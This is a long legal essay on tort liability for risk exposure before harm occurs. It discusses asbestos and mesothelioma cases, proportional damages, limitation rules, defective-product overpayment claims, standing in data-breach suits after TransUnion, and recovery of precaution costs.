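*Fairchild* left open how much each employer owed. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords decided that an employer should pay only for its share of the total risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if creating the risk was the basis of liability, the risk should also count as the damage. Suppose a claim is worth £200,000 and the only employer still able to pay was responsible for 20% of the exposure. Under *Barker*, the worker receives £40,000 and bears the loss from the other employers' insolvency.

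Parliament reversed this result within three months. Under section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006, any employer liable for a worker's mesothelioma on this basis owes the full £200,000 and must try to recover the other employers' shares from them. The Act covers only mesothelioma, so *Barker* can still limit damages for other diseases to which courts apply *Fairchild*.

Neither case lets a worker sue before mesothelioma develops, and the House of Lords confirmed in *Rothwell*, the pleural plaques case, that risk alone is not damage. That is in tension with treating the risk as the damage once the disease has appeared. The result makes more sense as a way of calculating compensation when a worker falls ill, with each employer paying for the share of the risk it created.

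### The case for charging in proportion

Three American scholars argued in the mid-1980s that companies should pay in proportion to risk. David Rosenberg's *The Causal Connection in Mass Exposure Cases* (1984), which the Connecticut judges cited in *Petriello*, proposed that courts treat exposed people as a group and make a company pay for the share of disease it caused. Glen Robinson argued for liability based on the risk itself, so that a company could pay before anyone fell ill. The economist Steven Shavell found that when causes are uncertain, a fixed probability threshold for liability can give companies too little or too much reason to be careful, while proportional liability makes their expected payments match the harm they cause.

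Suppose the factory could have prevented all 40 extra cancers by installing a $10 million filter. Leaving the filter out is plainly negligent, since it costs much less than the $40 million of harm. But under the more-likely-than-not standard, the factory pays no damages and saves $10 million by not installing it. If damages were proportional, the factory would owe $40 million without the filter, so installing it would save $30 million.

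The traditional rule also overcharges a company that causes more than half the cases. With 110 extra cancers instead of 40, the factory would owe $210 million for $110 million of harm. If it prevented 11 of the extra cases, the probability of causation would fall below 50% and it would owe nothing, so it would have no financial reason to prevent the other 99.

Judges disagree about how much lost-chance damages would deter medical negligence. The Massachusetts judges adopted them partly because the all-or-nothing rule "fails to deter" careless treatment of very ill patients. Lord Nicholls wanted the same reform but saw no reason to think it would change how doctors practise, since every doctor already knows that negligence can lead to a lawsuit. The deterrence argument is more convincing for a company deciding whether to buy a filter. The company can compare the filter's price with its likely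 liability, and it knows that everyone it exposes will have the same difficulty proving causation.

### Proof, double payment and people who never fall ill

To award proportional damages, a court must estimate how much the defendant raised the risk. Under the usual negligence rule, it needs only to identify who was hurt and who caused it. Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, defend liability for risk but accept that the size of a risk is often extremely hard to establish. If experts in the factory case disagreed by one percentage point either way about the added risk, the total award could be $30 million or $50 million. The dispute in *Dillon* was much wider. If the court waits for the cancers to appear, it can count them, but it still has to know how many would have occurred without the chemical.

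Someone who receives money for a risk and later sues successfully for the disease may be paid twice. In the original example this would rarely happen, since a patient with a 28.6% probability of causation would lose the second case. With 110 extra cancers, though, the factory could pay $110 million at exposure and another $210 million at onset. A court could avoid this by deducting the earlier payment or by applying the single-recovery rule, which may bar the later claim. Similarly, under the Massachusetts jury guidance *Loss of Chance*, a doctor can be liable for causing a death or for reducing the chance of survival, but not both.

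Even with that safeguard, the Massachusetts system is only partly proportional, because a family that proves the doctor probably caused the death still receives full damages, while a family that cannot prove it may receive a share. If negligence cuts the chance of survival from 60% to zero for 100 patients and from 40% to zero for another 100, it causes 100 deaths, but the doctors pay the equivalent of 140 full awards. Connecticut's approach to future harm avoids this surplus by also reducing awards when the probability of harm is above 50%.

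The hardest objection to paying people at exposure is that some of the money goes to people who never fall ill. In the worked example, the 860 people who do not develop the cancer receive $34.4 million of the $40 million. In *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, Scheuerman argues that a risk is only an estimate of what may happen and should not count as harm. She also argues that paying for it does not serve the law's aims of deterrence and compensation.

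Handfield and Pisciotta answer that someone exposed to a risk has worse prospects, and that a payment can make up for this even if the harm never comes. In their example, researchers accidentally expose a hospital visitor to radiation, which slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. No sum would properly compensate her once she was dying, but she might have accepted a modest sum beforehand in exchange for the risk.

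The choice between paying at exposure and paying at onset matters less if exposed people can insure against the cancer. At a fair price, with nothing added for the insurer's costs, a person with a 14% risk could use $40,000 to buy about $285,700 of cover, the same amount each patient would receive if damages were paid at onset. In practice insurers add their costs and may refuse people they know to have been exposed, so a court that wants the money to reach the sick would do better to order payment at onset. The factory may no longer exist by then, but a court could reduce that danger by collecting the $40 million at exposure and holding it for the people who become ill.

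## Does suing over a risk now prevent a claim if disease develops later?

If a worker accepts a small payment for his raised risk of cancer and later develops it, whether he can sue for the rest of his loss depends on how many times the law lets him sue and how long it lets him wait. Courts developed these rules for injuries that appear at once, such as broken legs, and the rules work badly together when one exposure causes two diseases many years apart.

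### One claim and several clocks

Under the *single-recovery rule*, a claimant must seek all losses from one wrong in one action. A man who breaks his leg in a crash cannot sue once for the hospital bill and again for lost wages. The rule spares defendants repeated lawsuits over the same event. It also covers future losses, so the claimant must seek those at the same trial. Under the traditional American rule, he must prove that they are more likely than not to occur.

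A *limitation period* is the time allowed for suing, often two or three years in American injury cases. It starts when the claim *accrues*, meaning when the claimant first has a right to sue. Courts have disagreed about when a claim accrues for diseases that go unnoticed for years. New York's highest court still held in 1981 that it accrued when the substance entered the body. By then, most courts had adopted the *discovery rule*, under which the period starts when the claimant knew, or should have known, of the injury. Alabama's legislature adopted this rule for asbestos claims in 1980, but the state's supreme court refused to revive claims that had already expired.

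A *statute of repose* sets a different deadline, which runs from the defendant's act, such as selling a product, and can expire before anyone is hurt. Discovering the injury late does not extend it.

Suppose a worker breathes asbestos in year 0 and develops asbestosis in year 15 and mesothelioma in year 30. The limitation period is two years, and any statute of repose bars claims after year 20.

| Rule | Asbestosis (year 15) | Cancer (year 30) |
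|---|---|---|
| Time runs from exposure | Too late since year 2 | Too late since year 2 |
| Discovery rule with single recovery | Can sue until year 17 | No claim, whether or not he sued over the asbestosis |
| Discovery rule with separate claims for separate diseases | Can sue until year 17 | Can sue until year 32 |
| The same, with a 20-year statute of repose | Can sue until year 17 | Too late since year 20 |

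Together, the discovery rule and the single recovery rule leave him with no good choice. If he sues in year 15, his roughly 15% chance of getting mesothelioma is too low for him to recover for it, and he cannot sue again in year 30. If he does not sue over the asbestosis by year 17, he can no longer sue over either disease.

### How courts separated the diseases

Henry Wilson had worked with asbestos insulation around Washington, D.C., since 1941. In February 1973 an X-ray showed mild asbestosis, and he applied for workers' compensation but did not sue. In February 1978 doctors found mesothelioma, and he died that May. His widow sued 14 companies a year later, and they argued that the three-year limit for suing had started with the 1973 X-ray. Ginsburg (1982), then a federal appeals judge, held in *Wilson v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* that time for the mesothelioma claim did not begin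 until the mesothelioma appeared.

Time limits exist mainly to protect evidence and to let defendants stop worrying about old events. Ginsburg accepted that the companies' reading would give them more security. But in these cases the parties argue about whether the claimant has a disease, what caused it and how much harm it has done, and evidence on these questions tends to improve with time. She also thought the companies' rule would cause needless lawsuits. A man with mild asbestosis may be content with workers' compensation, but if waiting would cause him to lose his cancer claim, he has a strong reason to sue over a cancer he will probably never have.

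Wilson's widow could claim only for the mesothelioma, because the time to sue over the asbestosis had expired. Wilson had never sued over the asbestosis, so Ginsburg did not have to decide whether a judgment in such a suit would have blocked the later one.

In 1982 a chemical containing benzene drenched William Hagerty while he was loading a barge in Puerto Rico. He felt dizzy, had leg cramps until he showered, and noticed a stinging in his hands and feet the next day. He sued for his fear of cancer and the cost of regular check-ups. Reavley (1986), in *Hagerty v. L & L Marine Services, Inc*, held that a jury could treat these symptoms as a physical injury, so Hagerty could seek damages for both, but not for a raised risk of cancer of 50% or less.

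The ruling let Hagerty sue, but it also meant that he could not safely have waited. In an earlier case about a toxic solvent, the same court had ruled that headaches, nausea and a loss of consciousness started the limitations period. If Hagerty later developed cancer, he would have no remedy for it. Reavley wrote that the rule would leave him "further victimized". He thought the rule worked badly even when cancer was probable. In one asbestos case, more than half of the people with comparable asbestosis had died of lung cancer. If every such worker recovered full cancer damages, over 40% of them would be paid for a cancer they never had.

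Reavley wanted courts to treat cancer as a separate claim, for which damages would be unavailable and the time limit for suing would not start until diagnosis. This suggestion was not part of the ruling. He hoped the full court would consider it in a suitable case, but he recorded in *William Hagerty v. L & L* that a majority of the judges did not vote to rehear this one.

The Texas Supreme Court considered this question in the case of Henry Pustejovsky, who poured metal at an Alcoa plant from 1954 to 1979. In 1982 a doctor told him he had asbestosis, and he sued the supplier Johns-Manville and settled for about $25,000. In 1994 he learned he had mesothelioma, and two months later he sued other suppliers. The lower courts thought the two-year limit for suing had started in 1982.

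Gonzales (2000), in *Pustejovsky v. Rapid-American Corp*, reversed the lower courts. Pustejovsky could not have recovered for mesothelioma in 1982, however diligent he was, because only about 15% of people with asbestosis develop it. Gonzales also doubted that a second suit was unfair to the companies. They already faced claims from workers who developed mesothelioma without having had asbestosis, and a claim from a worker who had asbestosis first left them no worse off.

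Under the *separate-disease rule*, which these cases helped develop, each distinct disease from the same exposure creates a separate claim with its own time limit. Gonzales found that most jurisdictions that had considered the question allowed separate actions. One exception was a 1986 federal appeals court decision applying Virginia law, which held that pleural thickening, a scarring of the membrane around the lungs, started the time limit for claims over every later asbestos disease.

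The Texas rule covers only workplace asbestos exposure, and only a second suit against a different defendant. Gonzales limited it to asbestos because judges and doctors understood that substance unusually well, and he knew of no other toxic exposure then in litigation for which that was true. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had gone further the year before, allowing a worker with mesothelioma to sue a company that had already defeated his earlier claim.

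Judges must also decide which diseases are distinct. In *Daley v. A.W. Chesterton* (2012), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a person can bring separate suits over two cancers from the same asbestos exposure. The law firm Duane Morris, in its note on the case, *Two Disease Rule No More*, predicted disputes about whether a later tumour is a new disease or has spread from the first.

### Why a later claim weakens the case for paying early

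Pennsylvania's courts adopted the separate-disease rule in 1992. James Simmons, Theodore Murray and William Giffear had pleural thickening but no symptoms. Their medical experts said asbestos had made them five times as likely to develop cancer and 300 times as likely to develop mesothelioma. Juries awarded two of them $350,000 each and the third $300,000, but all three lost their damages in 1996 because of the rule.

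Zappala (1996), in *Simmons v. Pacor, Inc*, upheld rulings that cancelled all three awards because the scarring did not impair the men's lungs and they could still sue if they became ill. He thought paying for the risk or fear of cancer now would undermine the separate-disease rule, and a man who did develop cancer could claim for his earlier fear then. He made an exception for the cost of medical monitoring, but the men had expressly declined to ask for it, so they received nothing.

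Under his reasoning, a single trial no longer has to settle Ann Petriello's whole future, which was the Connecticut judges' main argument for paying her in advance. Suppose 100 workers have asbestosis, 15 of them will develop mesothelioma, and damages are $1 million for each case of mesothelioma. Proportional damages would give each of the 100 workers $150,000, while the separate-disease rule would give $1 million to each of the 15 who develop mesothelioma. The companies would pay $15 million either way, but under the second rule all of it would go to people with cancer.

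That comparison assumes that in year 30 the defendant can still pay and the patient can prove what caused the disease, but neither is certain. Two of the companies that Pustejovsky sued filed for bankruptcy after the Texas Supreme Court had heard the case, and he died before it was decided. Causation is relatively easy to prove for mesothelioma because of its strong link to asbestos, but the patients in the earlier factory example could not prove it even after they fell ill. A second lawsuit is worth nothing to them, so the right to bring one does not weaken the argument for proportional damages.

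Ginsburg's later objection in *Ayers* also applies to Zappala's answer on fear, because that answer leaves out anyone who worries but never develops cancer.

Defendants object instead that they may pay for the same cancers twice. Kenneth Abrams and John Shaw sued several asbestos companies in the 1980s, when Pennsylvania still compensated people for an increased risk of cancer, and settled in 1993. Both developed lung cancer in 2002 and sued again, adding John Crane, a company they had not sued before. In *Abrams v. Pneumo Abex Corp* (2009), the majority let the claims against Crane proceed because a claim against one company is separate from a claim against another.

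Saylor, dissenting, pointed out that juries in the 1980s had awarded proportional damages for the added risk. The companies as a group had therefore already paid for the expected number of cancers, and they would pay again if those who became ill received full damages. In the example above, they would pay $30 million for $15 million of harm. Saylor was right about the total, but Crane had paid none of the earlier damages.

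### Keeping the first case open

English courts can postpone part of the decision instead of requiring a second lawsuit. The *Administration of Justice Act 1982* (1982) added section 32A to what is now the Senior Courts Act 1981, allowing judges to award *provisional damages*. The claimant receives compensation on the assumption that he will not develop a particular disease, and can apply for more if he does. He only has to show "a chance" of a serious disease or serious deterioration, so a probability well below 50% can be enough. The worker in the timeline could receive damages for asbestosis in year 15 and apply for more in year 30. WTLR's *Power v Bernard Hastie & Co Ltd & ors* (2022), a law report, describes a 1993 order of this kind that allowed a man exposed to asbestos to apply for further damages "without time limit".

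The claimant has to ask for provisional damages in his written case, and the future event should be easy to identify. A diagnosis of mesothelioma is a clear-cut event, but the gradual wear of a joint may not be. Guildhall Chambers' *Provisional Damages and the Need for a ‘Clear-Cut Event’* (2026) discusses a 25-year-old woman whose doctors failed to diagnose a hip disorder at birth. She had already needed a hip replacement and might need various operations later in life.

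Defendants can also refuse to settle on these terms. St John's Chambers' *Provisional damages in clinical neg claims* (2024) describes a claimant who accused lawyers of giving negligent advice about a settlement. The claim failed because the original defendant would have agreed only to a full and final payment. Section 32A also does not help a healthy person, because it applies to personal injury claims, and since *Rothwell* neither a raised risk nor pleural plaques count as personal injury in England.

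American courts sometimes use an *inactive docket*, a list of cases that the court holds without trying them. A worker with mild scarring files his claim before the deadline, and the court holds it until he meets set medical criteria. Because he has only one lawsuit, he does not need an exception to the single-recovery rule when he becomes ill. Under the Texas Legislature's *C.S.H.B. No. 1240*, a bill on asbestos claims, the state's supreme court would set up such a docket and write its procedures. Cases on the docket do not compete with those of sick claimants for trial dates or money, but the worker receives nothing in the meantime, and the company he is suing may fail before his case is heard.

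The parties can achieve something similar with a *tolling agreement*, a contract in which a potential defendant promises not to count a certain period towards the time limit. This is cheaper than filing a lawsuit that nobody wants to take to trial. But the agreement binds only the companies that sign it, and Wilson's widow would have needed 14 companies to sign.

### What a claimant can sign away

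Most settlements include a *release*, a promise not to sue again. In 1985 a federal appeals court applying Texas law relied on a release and the single-recovery rule to dismiss a worker's second asbestos suit against the same company. Four years later a Texas appeals court treated a worker's first suit and release as proof that he had known about his injury, so the deadline for his cancer claim had also passed.

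Pustejovsky avoided this problem partly because he had settled with a different company. His lawyer also told the Texas Supreme Court that the 1982 release was not in the record, so nobody could show that he had already received money for his risk of cancer.

A healthy person who settles a claim for monitoring or fear can give up a far larger claim for later disease. Suppose a resident accepts $400 for a scan and releases all claims arising from the exposure. If she later develops a cancer for which a court would award $1 million, she has probably given up that claim. The separate-disease rule keeps the cancer claim from being out of time, but it does not generally cancel the release. After *Daley*, Duane Morris advised defendants to seek releases covering all future cancers when they settle.

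A careful settlement therefore limits the release to the tests, the distress or the condition she already has, and states that she may still sue over any later disease. If the case ends in a judgment, the judge can expressly reserve her right to sue again, as Ginsburg noted in *Wilson*, citing the Restatement (Second) of Judgments. The Bio-Lab residents in Georgia left personal injury claims out of their proposed class, but an express reservation would be safer.

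Even a well-drafted reservation may not let her reargue every issue. Reavley accepted that findings in the first case might bind the parties in the second. If a jury decides in the monitoring case that the company took reasonable care, she may be unable to dispute that finding if she later sues over cancer.

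## Can people sue over a defective product or leaked data before anything goes wrong?

Someone who buys a product with a dangerous defect can argue that she lost money when she bought it, because she paid the price of a safe product and received an unsafe one. Lawyers call this an *overpayment* claim. It avoids the question of whether risk is a harm, because the loss is financial and doesn't depend on whether the product ever fails.

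According to Scheuerman, buyers of defective products sued in tort in the 1980s and mostly lost because they had not been hurt. In a 1985 opinion quoted by Peisch and Matloff, a federal appeals court wrote that the law grants "no cause of action for inchoate wrongs" when a company sells a defective product. In the 1990s buyers turned to contract law and argued that sellers had broken a *warranty*, a promise about the quality of the goods. More recently they have also claimed that sellers fraudulently hid the defect. Contract and fraud law routinely compensate financial loss, so the economic loss rule is less of an obstacle to these claims.

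### What a hidden danger does to a price

Suppose a company sells one million cars with a defect that will make 100 of them fail, and buyers who knew about it would have paid $500 less. On the overpayment theory the company owes $500 million. The expected cost of accidents may be very different, because it depends on how much harm each failure does:

| Average loss per failure | Expected accident cost | Accident cost per car | Total overpayment |
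|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $20 million | $20 | $500 million |
| $1 million | $100 million | $100 | $500 million |
| $5 million | $500 million | $500 | $500 million |
| $10 million | $1 billion | $1,000 | $500 million |

The totals match only if the average failure costs $5 million. Buyers might demand a larger discount than the accident figures justify because they overestimate a 1-in-10,000 chance, or because they would pay extra not to worry about their brakes. They might also demand too small a discount if they think of their own safety and ignore the pedestrians their cars could hit.

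The money also goes to different people. Every buyer receives $500 in overpayment damages, including the 999,900 whose cars never fail, while accident damages go only to people hurt by the 100 failures.

### Paying for one danger twice

Firestone tyres on Ford Explorers failed unusually often in the late 1990s, and some of the failures killed people. Owners whose tyres had worked perfectly also sued, seeking compensation for the risk of failure and the lower resale value of their vehicles. A trial judge let them sue on behalf of two nationwide classes, which covered more than 60 million tyres and 3 million vehicles.

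Easterbrook (2002), in *In the Matter of Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc., Tires Products Liability Litigation*, reversed that decision. He argued that if tort law fully compensates injured buyers, any payment to uninjured buyers is excessive. In his example, a company sells 1,000 widgets for $10,000 each. Ten fail and cause $50,000 of loss apiece, so the injured buyers receive $500,000, the whole cost of the defect. The expected loss per widget is $500, and if the 990 uninjured buyers each recover that amount for having overpaid, the company pays another $495,000. Its total payment is then nearly double the harm.

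Easterbrook accepted that a company has the right incentive to be careful if it owes either $500 to every buyer or $50,000 to every injured buyer. If it owes both, it will spend up to $995,000 to prevent $500,000 of harm. The excess is greater in the car example if each failure costs $1 million, because the company would pay about $600 million for $100 million of harm.

The argument assumes that injured people recover everything they lose. A buyer who could count on full compensation would have little reason to demand a discount, since she could sue to recover any losses. But no award fully compensates a person for being killed, and some injured people never sue. Part of the $500 may therefore reflect harm that no tort award will cover, and making the company compensate buyers for that part would not charge it twice.

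Easterbrook also ruled only on whether the buyers could sue together in one nationwide case, not on whether overpayment claims are valid. The trial judge had applied the law of Michigan and Tennessee, where Ford and Firestone had their headquarters. Easterbrook held that the law of each buyer's own state applied, which made a single nationwide case unmanageable. He thought most states would reject the overpayment theory, and cited decisions on the law of ten of them, but he left open whether Michigan and Tennessee were in the "favorable minority".

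Easterbrook saw practical difficulties even within one state. The tyres came in 67 designs, and Firestone and Ford had replaced about 30 million of them. An owner who sold an Explorer at the height of the publicity in 2000 may have lost money, while one who drove it until it wore out got everything he paid for. Easterbrook preferred to leave failure-prone products to the federal road safety regulator and to lawsuits by injured people.

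### Brakes that had not failed

Three years earlier, another federal appeals court had rejected an overpayment claim on simpler grounds. Owners of General Motors vehicles from model years 1989 to 1996 alleged that the pedal of their anti-lock brakes dropped to the floor in an emergency, so an average driver would think the brakes had failed and misuse them. The owners expressly excluded claims for injury and sought only the amount they had overpaid and the loss in resale value.

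Melloy (1999), in *Briehl v. General Motors Corporation*, upheld the dismissal of a suit by vehicle owners over allegedly defective brakes. The owners' brakes had worked, none of them had originally claimed to have sold a vehicle at a loss, and they had not said how much they had lost. Melloy wrote that a buyer has no claim when a product "performs satisfactorily and never exhibits an alleged defect". He doubted that the owners had lost anything, whereas Easterbrook's objection would apply even to owners who could prove a loss.

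Melloy's rule is harder to apply than it looks. If the owners were right, the pedal would drop in any of these vehicles when the driver braked hard. Whether the defect had appeared depends on whether a dropping pedal is enough or a crash is required.

Some state courts have been more receptive. Scheuerman cites a 1996 Illinois Supreme Court decision that revived a consumer fraud claim against Suzuki by owners whose vehicles had shown no defect. She also cites a 1997 Illinois decision that allowed a similar claim over sudden acceleration in the Audi 5000. In 2009 a Missouri appeals court let buyers of a Merck drug sue as a class. These rulings let the cases continue but did not award damages. Illinois is also among Easterbrook's ten states because he relied on a later lower-court decision there, so counting states for and against gives only a rough idea of the law.

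### The Toyota settlement

Toyota faced more than 200 lawsuits after reports in 2009 and 2010 that its cars accelerated out of control. Many of the owners had never experienced the problem. The federal road safety regulator had received 3,054 reports of sudden acceleration in Toyotas since January 2000, and 43% of them arrived in February and March 2010, during intense news coverage. Scheuerman reports that the regulator and NASA investigated and found that the most common cause was drivers pressing the wrong pedal. The regulator could trace only six of the incidents to the vehicle. The two mechanical problems were floor mats that trapped the accelerator and pedals that stuck, and Toyota repaired over five million cars.

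Toyota settled the owners' financial claims, and a federal judge in California approved the terms in 2013. They included cash for people who had sold their cars at reduced prices during the scare, and free brake-override systems for many cars still in use. These systems cut engine power when the driver presses both pedals. Because Toyota settled, no jury decided whether an owner of a trouble-free car had lost anything.

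Giving cash to people who had sold and repairs to people who had not makes sense, because only the sellers had lost money from the lower price. But their loss came largely from public alarm, which the investigators found was out of proportion to the defects. A company that compensates people for falls in market value is paying for losses caused by buyers' beliefs about a danger, even when those beliefs are wrong.

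### *TransUnion* and the right to be heard in federal court

A buyer who overpaid has lost money, which federal courts readily treat as an injury. A claimant who relies on risk alone may not get a hearing in federal court, because Article III of the United States Constitution requires claimants to have *standing*. To have standing, a claimant must have a concrete injury of their own that the defendant probably caused and the court can remedy.

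The leading case began in 2011, when Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a Nissan at a car dealership. TransUnion's credit check included an alert that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The salesman refused to sell to him, so his wife bought the car. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, and had put the same alert in the files of thousands of law-abiding people. Ramirez sued under the Fair Credit Reporting Act for himself and 8,184 others. A jury awarded them more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million.

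In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that only some members of a class action had standing to seek damages. TransUnion had sent misleading reports on 1,853 class members to other businesses during the seven months the case covered. Those members had standing because their injury resembled defamation. The parties agreed that TransUnion had not sent out reports on the other 6,332 members in that period. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared their files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer, and held that these members could not claim damages.

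The 6,332 argued that TransUnion might have sent out the alerts at any moment. Kavanaugh answered that the kind of risk a claimant must show depends on what she wants from the court:

- For an injunction, a risk of future harm can be enough if it is sufficiently imminent and substantial, because the order would prevent the harm.
- For damages, risk alone is not enough, unless exposure to it has caused some separate concrete harm.

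He gave the example of a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. A court can wait to see whether the driver hits her before deciding on damages, but it must decide on an injunction while the collision can still be prevented.

Waiting is much harder on people exposed to a latent disease. The exception for a separate harm could help those who have spent money because of the risk. The justices expressly left open whether distress about a risk could also qualify. The 6,332 people could not have used that argument, because they had not shown that they knew about the alerts.

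Congress cannot remove this obstacle by passing a statute. Kavanaugh imagined a law entitling every American to $100 from any business that broke a pollution rule anywhere in the country. Unharmed people could not sue under it in federal court. But state courts do not have to follow Article III, so a claimant who lacks standing in federal court may be able to bring the same claim in state court.

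### When stolen data becomes an injury

Data breach cases have tested *TransUnion* more than any other kind. A hacker copies names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from a company's computers, and criminals may later use them to borrow money in the victims' names. Most victims have lost nothing when they sue. They want the company to pay for credit monitoring, which, like medical monitoring, checks for a harm that may never come.

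Georgia's highest court allowed such a claim two years before *TransUnion*. A hacker had stolen the records of at least 200,000 patients from a clinic, demanded a ransom and, when the clinic refused, offered some of the data for sale. A lower court had dismissed the patients' claim, comparing them to a family who had failed to recover damages for their children's increased risk of cancer after a pest control company sprayed their home.

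Peterson (2019), in *Collins et al. v. Athens Orthopedic Clinic, P.A.*, reversed that ruling. The family had lost at a stage when they needed evidence, but the patients had only just filed their case, so the court had to accept their statement that they faced an "imminent and substantial" risk of identity theft. Peterson also distinguished theft from careless disclosure. In an earlier Georgia case, a bank had put a man's Social Security number in a court document, and nothing suggested that a criminal had seen it. A thief who steals data to sell has already taken several steps that lead to fraud. The patients would still have to prove the size of the risk later, and Peterson noted that this could become easier or harder depending on whether anyone stole their identities.

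The patients' request for an injunction failed when the case went back to the lower court, which rejected the underlying claim (Tushnet 2020, *Georgia "data breach as unfair trade practice" claim fails*). An order to improve security can protect patients against future breaches, but it cannot recover data that has already been sold.

Federal appeals courts have disagreed since 2021 about what must go wrong before someone can sue. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, was the first to rule after *TransUnion*. In *Clemens v. ExecuPharm*, it let a case go forward even though no identity theft had occurred, as IAPP's *Third Circuit shows how to establish standing in data breach cases* explains.

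The Fourth Circuit was stricter in *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance*, decided on 14 October 2025. Hackers had stolen the driver's licence numbers of nearly three million people from an insurer. Four of the victims sued on behalf of the whole group, and two of the four had found their numbers on the dark web, a hidden part of the internet where criminals trade stolen data. *2 Named Plaintiffs Have Standing To Pursue Claims Stemming From Data Breach* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that only those two could continue. The judges treated the posting as a present injury to privacy. They would accept a risk of identity theft as a ground for standing only if it was imminent and, at a minimum, greater than 33%.

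Meal, in *Time for SCOTUS to Step In*, welcomes the use of a percentage but thinks it should be 50%. He also finds the decision inconsistent, because the judges held that a leaked number on the dark web is sure to reach the public but said elsewhere that no particular number is certain to find a buyer. That criticism is fair, which suggests that the two successful claimants were not much worse off than the other two.

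Either percentage would exclude nearly everyone, since a 33% risk for each of three million people would mean about a million thefts. The threshold also has little to do with whether victims are right to protect themselves. If monitoring costs $100 and would prevent a $5,000 loss, it is worth buying once the risk exceeds 2%.

Recent decisions have mostly favoured defendants. In November 2025 a Wisconsin appeals court dismissed a claim by workers whose employer had suffered a data breach, because they alleged only a risk of future harm (Mealey's, *Wis. Appeals Court*, 2025). So suing in state court is not always easier than suing in federal court. On 23 April 2026 a federal judge in Georgia dismissed a claim by a customer of Bitcoin Depot, which runs cryptocurrency cash machines, because he had not described any specific misuse of his data (Maatman, Bjork and Garippo, *Georgia Federal Court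 Holds That To Establish Article III Standing To Sue*, 2026). The judge gave a sale on the dark web as an example of misuse that would count (Orrick, 2026). The clinic's patients alleged such a sale, so they might have met the federal test too.

Even actual misuse of leaked data may not be enough to sue. After a 2019 cyberattack on a Puerto Rico hospital affected 522,493 patients, somebody opened a mobile phone account in one patient's name, and she spent time and money repairing her credit. The First Circuit held on 11 June 2026 that she lacked standing because she had not adequately connected the account to the attack (Inside Class Actions, *First Circuit Scrutinizes Causation Issues to Find No Article III Standing*, 2026). If victims wait for harm before suing, as Kavanaugh recommended, those affected by several breaches may be unable to show which one caused it.

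Claimants who establish standing must still prove negligence. Peterson warned that a criminal's involvement makes the injury easier to show but may make it harder to blame the company that was robbed. He also cited a Georgia decision from earlier in 2019, about a state agency that had carelessly disclosed personal information. The plaintiff argued that everyone owes a duty "to all the world not to subject others to an unreasonable risk of harm", and the court rejected his claim.

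## Who pays for precautions against a danger that someone else created?

People sometimes spend their own money to prevent a harm that someone else has made more likely. Someone pays for credit monitoring after a data breach, a landowner clears a firebreak as a neighbour's fire approaches, or a company repairs a loose wall before it falls into the street. If the precaution works, the person who paid for it has an expense but no injury. Under the present-injury rule, that person would have had a better claim if they had done nothing and the harm had occurred.

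### Section 919 and the forest fire

The American Law Institute addressed the problem in 1939, in section 919 of its first Restatement of Torts. Under that section, a person whose legally protected interests are endangered by someone else's "tortious conduct" can recover what she reasonably spends to avert the harm. She can also recover for harm she suffers in the attempt, such as burns. The Restatement (Second) keeps the rule under the same number and adds a separate paragraph for people who are already injured and spend money to avoid further harm.

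According to the federal government, sparks from a Chesapeake and Ohio locomotive on 6 May 1938 set fire to brush that the railway should have cleared from beside its track in Virginia. The railway did nothing to put out the fire, which burned 560 acres of private woodland and came within about 2,500 feet of the George Washington National Forest before the US Forest Service extinguished it. The government sued for its costs of $1,928.20, but the trial judge dismissed the claim because nobody had asked the Forest Service to help.

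The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Chesapeake & O. Ry. Co* (1942) reversed that decision. The court thought that an owner with a fire approaching her land is not a volunteer, since circumstances can compel a person to act as effectively as physical force. It allowed the claim under a Virginia statute on firefighting costs and in tort, citing section 919. The same court applied both rules in a later appeal, *Chesapeake & O. Ry. Co. v. United States*, once the facts had been established.

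Section 919 is closely related to the duty to mitigate, the rule about avoidable losses on which Geistfeld bases his defence of medical monitoring. If the law reduces an injured person's damages for failing to take a precaution, it seems fair for her to recover the cost when she does take it. In *Smith v. Okerson* (New Jersey, 1950), the court described reasonable protective measures as "often the duty and always the right" of the injured party. A decision in the Environmental Law Reporter (1992) cites authority that she can recover the cost even if the measures fail.

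The duty to mitigate, however, usually applies to someone who already has a claim. Lawyers can therefore read section 919 in two ways. On a narrow reading, it only determines what a claimant can recover once she has proved a tort, so someone who was only endangered by carelessness would get nothing. On a broad reading, the danger and reasonable spending to avert it are enough to create liability.

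The Fourth Circuit's decision supports the broad reading, because the fire never reached the government's land. The only losses were the cost of fighting the fire and some equipment it destroyed. But the judges did not discuss the harm requirement, and they could also rely on a statute. The wording of the Restatement (Second) is better evidence. If a claimant always had to prove an injury first, its separate paragraph for people already injured would be unnecessary, except in torts such as trespass that do not require damage.

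Ellen Bublick, writing in Jotwell, reviews one of the few articles on the question, Donal Nolan's *Preventive Damages* (2016). Nolan would allow recovery in at least some cases, partly because refusing it encourages people to wait for the injury. He also draws a parallel with the rules that reduce a careless victim's damages. Bublick replies that when a neighbour builds a swimming pool, a parent may be careless if she doesn't fence her own garden to protect her toddler, but it does not follow that the neighbour must pay for the fence. Her example is a good reply to an argument that rests on the parallel alone, but it is a weaker objection to section 919, because building a pool is not normally negligent.

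The Principles of European Tort Law, a model code written by academics, count reasonable spending to prevent threatened damage as a form of damage. Bublick reports that this is apparently the law in Germany and France, while Nolan thinks most common lawyers would struggle to say whether it is the law in their own countries.

### Dangerous buildings in England and Canada

The economic loss rule is another obstacle to recovering the cost of precautions. The third Restatement justifies the rule mainly on the grounds that people can allocate financial risks by contract and that liability for financial loss could be unlimited and out of proportion to the defendant's fault. These reasons are weak when a landowner fights a stranger's fire, but stronger when the claimant bought the thing that poses the danger, because repairing it also gives her a better product.

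The leading English case is *Murphy v Brentwood District Council* (1990). The council had approved a defective design for a house's foundations on an independent contractor's negligent advice. The house was badly damaged, and the owner sold it at a loss and sued the council. The House of Lords rejected his claim and overruled its own 1977 decision in *Anns v Merton*. It held that an owner who discovers a dangerous defect before anyone gets hurt has suffered only a financial loss, which he generally cannot recover in negligence.

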